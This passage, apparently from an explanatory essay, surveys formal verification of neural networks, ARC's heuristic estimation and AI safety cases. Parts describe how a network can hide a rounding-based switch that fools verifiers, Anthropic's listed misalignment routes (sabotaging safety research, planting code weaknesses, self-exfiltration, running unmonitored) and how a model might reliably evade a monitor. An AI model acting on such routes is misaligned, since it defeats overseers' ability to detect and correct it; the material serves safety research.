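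Young (2025) argues from information theory, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. This is closer to the difficulty with fraud. An incomplete specification can still rule out particular harms, as the payment limit does. Young proposes looking for safety limits that physical devices enforce regardless of what the software does.

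### What happened to ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 proposal, set it up. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

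In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have developed specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary skills would therefore probably arrive without ARIA's funding. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the strand to tools for modelling and proof.

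ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for uses such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat. But according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had already disproved the idea that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser, as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

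ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American programme gives good reason to think that such work can succeed. Attackers repeatedly tried to break into a helicopter and other real systems with formally verified components, and those components withstood the attacks. The main problem was the labour of writing the proofs, which AI can now write much faster.

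The revised programme still faces the specification problem. Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore also funding ways to help people write and audit these, for example by showing them surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. It also funds research on how groups of people can agree on acceptable risks.

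Most of what ARIA now wants to verify resembles the payment program more than the language model behind it. Engineers can specify what a secure connection or correct Android code should do, and a verified container can limit an agent's actions whatever its weights are. Such a container could enforce a £10,000 spending limit, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying £400 for chairs that don't exist.

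## What has been proved about neural networks so far?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove statements of this form:

For every input in this set, the network's output satisfies this condition.

A verifier might try to prove that a network still applies the label "stop sign" to every image that differs only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Verifiers can now handle some networks with more than a hundred million weights, as long as the set of inputs is narrow. Nobody has proved anything similar about a large language model for every prompt it might receive.

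### Bounds and splits

The usual building block in this research is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so relu(*z*) is the larger of *z* and 0. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

Suppose the claim is that f(x) never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Trying values of x cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many. The simplest method instead works out the range of each part separately:

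- relu(x) is between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so relu(x − 1) is between 0 and 1.
- f(x) is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose. The upper bound of 2 combines relu(x) = 2 with relu(x − 1) = 0, but the first requires x = 2 and the second requires x to be at most 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods make "stupid mistakes" of this sort but work well in practice.

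One remedy is to split the range at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on:

- If x is between 0 and 1, relu(x − 1) is 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The two cases cover the whole range, so f never exceeds 1. In the second case, the verifier has to keep the formulas for the two parts until x cancels. If it used only their ranges, it would again get an upper bound of 2.

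A network with *n* ReLUs may need a split for each one, which gives up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Far fewer are usually needed, because a ReLU needs no split if its input cannot change sign. In the example, x is never negative, so relu(x) is x.

Better bounds can also replace splits. Since relu(*z*) is never less than *z*, relu(x − 1) is at least x − 1, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 over the whole range. This argument replaces the ReLU with a straight line that never goes above it. Any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 meets that condition, but some don't help here. With α = 0, the bound is only f(x) ≤ x, and x can be as large as 2. The best current verifiers adjust these slopes automatically and split only when the bounds are still too loose.

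### Three hundred units in 2017

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only tiny networks, such as ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled much larger networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 networks could replace using less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

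Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested cases. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another claim, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about four and a half days of computing. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It made about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the rest.

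One of the specifications was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score for a distant, slower aircraft. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but people decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So even with five inputs and a well-understood task, the first attempt at a specification did not match what people wanted.

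Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers have improved greatly on the networks people care about, but this worst case still applies to them.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in this year's main competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, either proving the claim or finding a counterexample, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

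| Networks | Weights | Claim | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Aircraft advice meets a rule throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | A photograph keeps its label when pixels change within limits | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | As above | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | As above | 123 of 200 by α,β-CROWN, 200 by a tool called ACT |

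The number of weights is not the main difficulty. VGGNet-16 has almost two thousand times as many as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every claim about it. Some of those claims let only one pixel change, so most of the network's ReLUs can vary only a little. Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies computed numbers together and takes exponentials. The benchmark's designers had already made the transformers shallower and narrower than usual. They had also removed images that were easy to settle, so the score understates what verifiers can do with transformers of this size.

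Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this training makes them less accurate. One network in the competition, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, was trained to make its answers provable when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. It labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent of test images keep the correct label under all such changes. A network of the same design trained for a limit of 8 steps labels only 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent.

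All these image proofs concern small changes to particular photographs. They do not show that a network recognises every stop sign, because nobody has a formal description of every image that contains one. Claims about control networks are easier to state formally, because the inputs are measurements with a clear meaning. The competition included 12 safety claims about small control systems over their entire range of states, with networks of up to about 4,000 weights. Three tools settled all 12.

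### Who checks the verifier?

The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 statements about the vision transformers. Its method for them may be much better than the winner's, but ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems and came tenth overall. The competition's rules cannot establish whether all 200 claims are correct. The organisers check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they count a claim of proof as wrong only if somebody finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find one.

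Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such failure. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none, although Stony Brook University's team built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its users are still trusting a large program that few people have read closely.

A certificate would remove most of that trust. For the small example, call the two ReLUs' outputs *a* = relu(x) and *b* = relu(x − 1). The claim is that *a* − *b* ≤ 1. A certificate could consist of the split at x = 1 and these inequalities:

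| Case | Inequalities to add up | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x between 0 and 1 | *a* − x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1, −*b* ≤ 0 | *a* − *b* ≤ 1 |
| x between 1 and 2 | *a* − x ≤ 0, x − *b* ≤ 1 | *a* − *b* ≤ 1 |

A checker confirms that the cases cover the range, that each inequality holds in its case, and that the sums are right. In larger problems the certificate also lists how many times to count each inequality, and the checker confirms that none of these multipliers is negative. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a whole run as a tree of cases, with a checked certificate or a counterexample at the end of every branch. The 1997 four-colour scripts had much the same structure.

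According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, so researchers turned to checking its output instead. They have produced a checker that has itself been proved correct. It uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a language that lets people prove things about their programs. An earlier checker, built into the verifier Marabou, is less trustworthy because it uses rounded arithmetic, as Marabou does.

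Few verifiers produce certificates, and the certificates can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that makes them 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average. Verifiers also have to switch off some of their shortcuts when they record a proof, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The competition's organisers would like to require certificates eventually, but they still did not in 2026.

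### Exact numbers and rounded ones

A certificate in exact arithmetic can be correct and still describe a slightly different network from the one a computer runs, because the computer rounds its calculations. Katz and colleagues knew this in 2017. Their solver, Reluplex, used rounded arithmetic for speed, measured the accumulated error from time to time, and restarted part of the calculation if the error grew too large. They stated that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

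Rounding has caused trouble in the competition too. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had proved the claim.

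A dishonest supplier could do much more with rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect details of the computer they run on, such as its precision and the order in which it adds numbers. For instance, a designer could connect a hidden switch to a sum such as (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, which rounding can change from 1 to 0. The network would then behave well in the verifier's analysis and differently in use. Every verifier Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable.

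Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch by accident, just as a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger a bug in Lean's kernel. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier needs a proof about the rounded calculation that the actual machine performs. Szász and colleagues argue that such a proof takes far more computing.

### Language models, one prompt at a time

A verifier can treat all small changes to a photograph as one continuous set, but text has no obvious equivalent. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if prompts are restricted only by length, a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every prompt. To do better, the verifier needs a structured description of the allowed prompts and must also make some use of the model's internals.

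*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives tighter bounds for transformers than earlier methods, and its advantage grows with the number of layers. Memory is another obstacle, because the standard verification programs need to fit all their matrices on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from the training of large models to divide the work among several processors. Both improvements help with existing kinds of claims, mostly about small changes to one input.

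The competition includes a benchmark about chatbots, called safeNLP. One of its tasks is to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing the lists for all the rewordings. The verifier had to prove that the network gives the right label to every point in the box.

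The top two tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a list of numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A rewording nobody thought of may also fall outside a box that has a valid proof. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers it takes as input.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) analyses actual language models by fixing the prompt and exploring the possible replies. The program repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished reply and uses the model to compute the probability of each possible next token. Each completed reply then passes or fails an automatic test. Suppose the passing replies found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the failing ones 0.12. The other 0.18 is still unexplored, so the chance of a passing reply is between 0.70 and 0.88,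 whatever the remaining replies contain.

They tried this on five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks, many of them designed to provoke bad replies. They call a prompt safe if the chance of a passing reply is at least 90 per cent, and risky if it is lower. On a test for toxic language, the results for two of the models were:

| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
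|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes, which is impressive for models of this size, and random sampling with the same budget identified far fewer of the risky prompts. But the replies were at most 32 tokens long, or about two dozen words, and the number of replies to explore grows rapidly with length. A prompt classed as "safe" could still get a toxic reply one time in ten, which would be far too often if the replies were instructions for making a nerve agent.

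The automatic test for toxicity is another neural network, so the guarantee covers only that network's verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Their bounds are most convincing as evidence that a model is unsafe, because a few bad prompts are enough to show that. Safety on 300 prompts is weak evidence of safety on prompts chosen by an attacker.

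They also looked at two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some of the reasoning contained draft code that passed a security test. For 22 per cent of these drafts with one model and 49 per cent with the other, the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing the test. Checking only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

### Proofs from understanding a network

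Most verifiers are given a network's weights but not the algorithm those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the algorithm makes proofs shorter.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs and wrong for about 13,000. The claim "this model always outputs the largest number" would usually have been false. The researchers instead proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

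Each model's attention mechanism gives every input number a share of the attention, and the model outputs the value that gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4, so the largest number usually leads by a wide margin. The margin is small for an input such as 20, 19, 19, 19, because the three 19s together get almost as much attention as the 20.

Part of this design lets the proof combine cases. For example, a transformer of this kind provably gives the right answer on the input 5, 9, 20, 12 if it does so on every input that ends in 12 and otherwise uses only 5, 12 and 20, and on every input that ends in 12 and otherwise uses only 9, 12 and 20. The proof therefore has to consider only combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 260,000. It also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which saves more work but loosens the bound.

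Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, including 100 that are shorter still and rely on approximations to the learned weights. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combine inputs into three-number cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the learned attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
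| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A short proof with cruder approximations | 2 million | Under 0.001% |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times less work but loses five percentage points. Those five points would matter a great deal for a safety claim, because they represent nearly 800,000 inputs on which the proof does not rule out an error by the model.

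Each strategy consists of a program that calculates a number from a model's weights and a theorem that guarantees this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Gonthier had also paired a program with a theorem for reducible configurations. Because each theorem applies to every model of this design, the researchers could run the programs on all 151 models, and on another 604 that handled lists of different lengths, without writing a new proof for each.

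The shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and they gave better bounds when that understanding was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations of a network. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for the worst the missing part could do, which makes the bound worse.

### When small errors add up

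Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle *compounding structureless errors*. The table of attention scores in their models is very nearly one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with this pattern causes only a small error.

But calculating the whole table takes time, because it is a product of several learned matrices. To save time, the researchers tried simplifying each matrix separately, but then they had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

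Suppose a network adds up 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 100. If the signs are like independent coin tosses, the total is typically about 1. Proving that it stays near 1 requires explaining why the errors mostly cancel, and for a trained network there may be no short explanation. The gap between the worst case and the typical case grows much larger when errors are multiplied through many layers.

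These models also had only one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. Later work has mostly become more precise about small parts of a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) takes the part that seems to perform a particular task, together with a finite set of inputs and possible answers. A solver can then check, for example, whether that part gives the same answers as the full model on those inputs. This is better than judging an explanation from a few examples, but it proves nothing about inputs outside the chosen set.

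### Accepting an estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, works on *heuristic arguments*, which do not require certainty. Researchers assume that quantities are independent unless they know of a reason to think otherwise, which lets them calculate a likely total for the 10,000 errors instead of a worst case. ARC's Mark Xu discussed the idea on the podcast AXRP (2023).

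Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about problems they cannot solve. For example, about one number in 13 below a million is prime, and 500,000 pairs of whole numbers add up to a million. If the two numbers in each pair were prime independently of each other, about 500,000/13², or 3,000, pairs would consist of two primes. The true number is 5,402, mainly because nearly all primes are odd, and if one number in a pair is odd, the other is too. Although the estimate is low by almost a factor of two and is not a proof, it is still a good reason to expect that a million is not a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

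ARC wants to estimate the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe too rare to show up in tests. Its post *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one such catastrophe by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. But about three million tests of each event would be enough to estimate the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied to get the probability of the catastrophe.

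The estimate's weak point is that all three things might have a common cause, just as two proof checkers might share a bug. The true probability could then be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimator would have to detect that common cause in the model's weights, even if the model had an incentive to hide it.

In 2025 ARC settled on a more specific goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that, given enough information about a network's structure, some method of calculation can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. Proving this would not by itself provide a usable method for a language model, because somebody would still need to find the structural information.

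The practical results are modest. On small language models, ARC's methods estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that they did not beat a deliberate search for inputs that cause those outputs. The researchers then moved to simpler, untrained networks with random weights, as the talk *Low probability estimation* explains. In 2026 ARC was running a public contest for better estimates on such networks.

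*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the larger plan, which is to build an estimator that a model cannot fool and train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. The plan still requires a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world as good or bad, and the estimator has to work on rare behaviour that has no effect on training performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions how an explanation could reliably include a model's hidden scheming without also using its limited capacity on every other irrelevant detail. In a later comment, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that its answers were much clearer in 2026 but might not be more comforting.

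### A complete list that is too long

The four-colour proof needed discharging to show that its list of cases was complete. Completeness is easier to show for a network of n ReLUs, because each ReLU is either on or off and the 2ⁿ combinations therefore cover every input. But nobody knows how to make that list short for a large trained network, whereas the 1997 four-colour proof needed only 633 configurations to deal with infinitely many maps.

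A verifier can look for a shorter list of cases by trial and error, but it may not find one short enough to finish checking. The problem is NP-complete, which suggests that sometimes no such list exists. If every true claim about a ReLU network had a reasonably short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be the same, contrary to a conjecture that most experts believe. Particular networks may still have short proofs, especially if developers train them with verification in mind.

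The three-number argument of Gross and colleagues is probably the closest thing in this research to an unavoidable set. It replaces millions of inputs with a much smaller but complete list of cases, and it holds for every model of the same design. But it depends on that design having a single layer of attention, and nobody has found a similar shortcut for models with dozens of layers and other calculations between them.

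A theorem about the design alone could never prove a language model safe, because a safe model and a dangerous one can have exactly the same design and differ only in their weights. The four-colour proof could rely on Euler's formula because the formula holds for every map. A safety proof has to use facts about the particular weights, which further training changes.

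## Can a safety argument in ordinary language be checked like a proof?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so developers argue for its safety in ordinary language and support the argument with tests. Engineers have written such arguments, called safety cases, about reactors, railways and aircraft for decades. Software can check much of the reasoning in a safety case, but usually not whether the case covers every way harm could happen.

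### The parts of a safety case

The top claim in a safety case is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sub-claims support it, and each sub-claim is supported by further sub-claims or by evidence, such as a test result. At every level, its writers explain why the lower claims support the one above. Safety cases became common in Britain after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988 and a public inquiry recommended that operators write one for every platform.

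The company whose AI agent pays suppliers could write a very short safety argument whose top claim is that the agent will not spend more than £10,000 of the company's money in a month.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can spend money only through the payment program | Engineers searched the agent's files and mailbox for card numbers and bank passwords, and found none |
| The payment program never pays out more than £10,000 a month | A formal proof |
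| Nobody changes the payment program during the month | Access controls and a log of changes |

The top claim follows from the three sub-claims, and one of them has a proof. The weak point is the claim that the agent has no other way to spend money. The agent can write emails, so it could ask someone in the accounts department to pay a supplier by hand. The engineers' search for passwords would not reveal this, because they were looking for ways the agent itself could pay.

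### A complete list, with every item dealt with

Many safety cases follow the same plan as the four-colour proof. The authors list the ways harm could happen and argue that each is prevented, or at least unlikely enough.

| | Four-colour proof | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| **The list is complete** | Every possible minimal counterexample contains a configuration from the list | Every way that harm could happen is on the list |
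| **Each item is dealt with** | No minimal counterexample contains a configuration from the list | Safeguards prevent each kind of harm |
| **Why believe the list is complete?** | Euler's formula makes the total charge 120 on every map | Usually, because knowledgeable people could think of nothing else |

Engineers have methods that rely less on imagination. In one, which the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s, a team goes through a diagram of a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, or flow in the wrong direction. The team can cover every pipe because a plant has a finite number of them. The method works less well for a language model, which can affect the world through anything a reader might do with its words.

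Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an unusually explicit argument of this kind. It mainly covers two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic was using only internally. In the section on *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe:

- making less than full effort on safety research in general
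- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- planting weaknesses in code for later models to use
- corrupting the training data of later models
- escaping to outside computers and running there
- running unmonitored inside Anthropic's own systems
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic then divides the expected harm into three parts. The first is harm through one of the eight routes from misalignment that arises by itself, the second is harm from such misalignment in any other way, and the third is harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately created. This division is complete by logic alone, since any route is either on the list or not.

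Anyone can make a list of cases complete by adding "anything else" at the end, but they must then deal with that case too. In the early 1970s, Heesch could have added "any map that contains none of these" to his thousand reducible configurations. He would then have had to show that no minimal counterexample was such a map, which he could not do. The corresponding step in Anthropic's argument is Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic supports it essentially by saying that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could play out and found these routes.

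That is a reasonable judgement for people who know the systems well, and perhaps the best anyone could offer. But nothing like the total of 120 in the four-colour proof shows that the list of routes is complete. The arguments about all eight routes could be correct even if there were a ninth.

### The premise about the computer

The notations engineers use to draw safety cases were strongly influenced by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*, he analysed an argument as a *claim* drawn from *data* by means of a *warrant*, a general reason for moving from the data to the claim. *Backing* supports the warrant, a *qualifier* such as "presumably" gives the strength of the conclusion, and a *rebuttal* lists exceptions.

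Suppose the claim is that the company's twenty chairs arrived. The data is a signed delivery note, and the warrant is that staff sign only for goods they have received. The backing is the company's training and audits. The qualifier is "presumably", and a possible rebuttal is that someone forged the signature. In safety-case notations, engineers draw claims and evidence as boxes, join them with arrows, and write the reasoning and assumptions beside them.

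In *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, Aberdein compares two ways of setting out Appel and Haken's proof in this scheme, Jesús Alcolea Banegas's and his own.

| | Alcolea | Aberdein |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Five colours are enough, three sometimes are not, and a computer has verified every type of map | Every configuration in the set is reducible |
| **Warrant** | The computer was properly programmed and its hardware has no defects | The set is unavoidable |
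| **Backing** | Technology and programming are reliable enough | Ordinary mathematics |
| **Rebuttal** | None | A mistake in the mathematical reasoning, or a fault in every computer that ran the tests |

Alcolea's version makes explicit a premise that is not in the theorem, that somebody programmed the computer properly. He concluded that the proof lacks rigour and might even have missed a counterexample. But he described the data wrongly, because the computer tested configurations, not every type of map. As a result, the claim that the list is complete is buried in his statement about what the computer did.

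Aberdein makes completeness explicit, and his qualifier is "almost certainly". He considers human error far more likely than computer error in this proof. However, he mentions only reasoning and hardware in his rebuttal, and it isn't obvious which of these would include a bug in the reducibility program.

Toulmin's critics complain that different people can diagram the same argument in incompatible ways. Aberdein sees this as useful, because the differences show where people disagree about what the argument depends on. A reviewer of a safety case could ask two people to diagram it separately, then compare the assumptions they list.

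He also distinguishes *rebutting* an argument, by giving independent reasons to think its conclusion is false, from *undercutting* it, by showing that the reasoning fails. Heawood undercut Kempe's proof without rebutting it, since four colours are enough after all. Much criticism of AI safety cases also undercuts the argument without rebutting it.

### What software can check

If someone translates a safety case into formal logic, a program can find several sorts of fault. Here is how they might appear in the argument about payments:

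| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| **Invalid inference** | The program may spend £10,000 and a company card £2,000, and the authors conclude that the total is at most £10,000 |
| **Missing link** | The authors assert that the agent has no card, with no evidence or further argument |
| **Contradiction** | One part assumes that payments go out at once, and another that a person has two days to cancel them |
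| **Circularity** | The monitor must be good because no fraud has got past it, and no fraud can have got past it because the monitor is good |

Besides rejecting invalid inferences, a checking program can look for an imaginary situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the authors forget to state that the payment program is the only way to spend money, the checking program could return a situation in which £50,000 is spent another way. The authors would then have to add the missing premise, and readers could ask whether it is true.

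A proof checker cannot determine whether the list of routes in a safety case is complete. If someone enters "the list of routes is complete" as an assumption, the checker will accept it, as Lean accepts any axiom a user adds. For a safety case, a printed list of everything the conclusion depends on may be more useful than confirmation that the logic is valid.

Translation can also hide faults. Suppose a company writes that its model is safe because it passed the safety tests, and that safe models can have access to customers' accounts. In the first statement "safe" means "passed our tests", and in the second it means "will not harm customers". If the translator uses one symbol for both, the inference becomes valid and the checker accepts it, because it cannot check whether the translation is faithful. With two symbols, the checker would correctly find a gap.

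### Twenty premises at 99 per cent

Even if a deduction is flawless, its conclusion is uncertain when its premises are. Suppose a safety case has 20 premises, each with at most a 1 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of those chances, which is at most 20 per cent. The deduction therefore guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 80 per cent likely to be true.

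The true figure depends on whether the premises tend to fail together. If each has exactly a 1 per cent chance of being false:

| How the premises fail | Chance that all 20 are true |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 80% |
| Independently of one another | 81.8% |
| All together or not at all | 99% |

If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. People can therefore reasonably be more confident in the conclusion than the argument alone justifies, but only if they have evidence from outside the argument.

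Aberdein suggests that a proof whose steps differ in certainty should get the qualifier of its least certain step. This works for his own examples, in which some steps are valid only under stricter or looser rules of logic. It doesn't work for probabilities, because it would rate this safety case 99 per cent certain.

To guarantee at least a 99 per cent chance that 20 premises are all true, we could allow each at most a 0.05 per cent chance of being false. The 1997 four-colour proof needed 633 configurations to be reducible. If each had independently had a 99 per cent chance of being reducible, the chance that all of them were would have been less than 0.2 per cent. The proof works because the team demonstrated that every configuration was reducible, rather than relying on each being very likely to be.

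The doubts about an argument can also be much larger than the risk it is meant to establish. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed this out in 2010 in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose the authors of a safety case calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, and there is a 20 per cent chance that their argument is unsound. If it is unsound, suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

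0.8 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.2 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/5,000

This is 200 times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a more precise calculation would hardly change it.

Authors can compensate by supporting a claim in several ways, so that it stands even if one of them fails. This helps much less if those supports share a premise. In its August report, Anthropic argues under Claim 1 that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing them. Many of the later arguments rely on this conclusion. For example, Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, and treats that as evidence that there is none. If a model could hide its misalignment, this evidence would lose most of its value, and so would the evidence from earlier models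 and from alignment tests.

Anthropic also argues that a model trying to do harm inside the company would probably try many times, that many of these attempts would be monitored, that staff would probably detect at least one, and that they could then probably prevent serious harm. If a monitor catches only one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, all of thirty attempts would escape it only about 4 per cent of the time, so even a weak monitor can be useful. But the attempts would not be independent if the model had found a reliable way round the monitor, because it could use the same method every time.

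### Rushby and Graydon

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, has long argued for making safety cases more formal. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), he separates doubts about logic (whether the conclusion follows from the premises) from doubts about knowledge (whether the premises are true). If the reasoning is strictly deductive, software can remove the doubts about logic, and reviewers can spend their time on the evidence, which Rushby does not think software can judge.

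In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015), Patrick Graydon of NASA surveyed proposals to formalise safety arguments and found it unclear whether doing so improves the arguments, or improves them enough to be worth the effort. He warned that it might make them worse by limiting their readers to people who know formal logic. That could exclude pilots and maintenance engineers, who are often the people most likely to notice a false premise. Graydon wanted experiments to settle the question.

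Whether formalising is worthwhile depends on which mistakes people make. If they often draw conclusions that don't follow, Rushby's approach would catch many of them. If they more often rely on poor evidence or overlook a hazard, it would help mainly by making the premises easier to find. Language models have since made translation into logic much cheaper, which weakens Graydon's objection about cost, but formal logic is still no easier for a maintenance engineer to read.

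### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a bay beside one of the tanks and touched a very hot air duct.

The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had produced for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review of the accident, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

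The authors had listed a fire in the bay as a hazard but wrongly rated it improbable. Kempe made the same kind of mistake in his attempted proof of the four-colour theorem, where he included the case of a vertex of degree five but handled it incorrectly.

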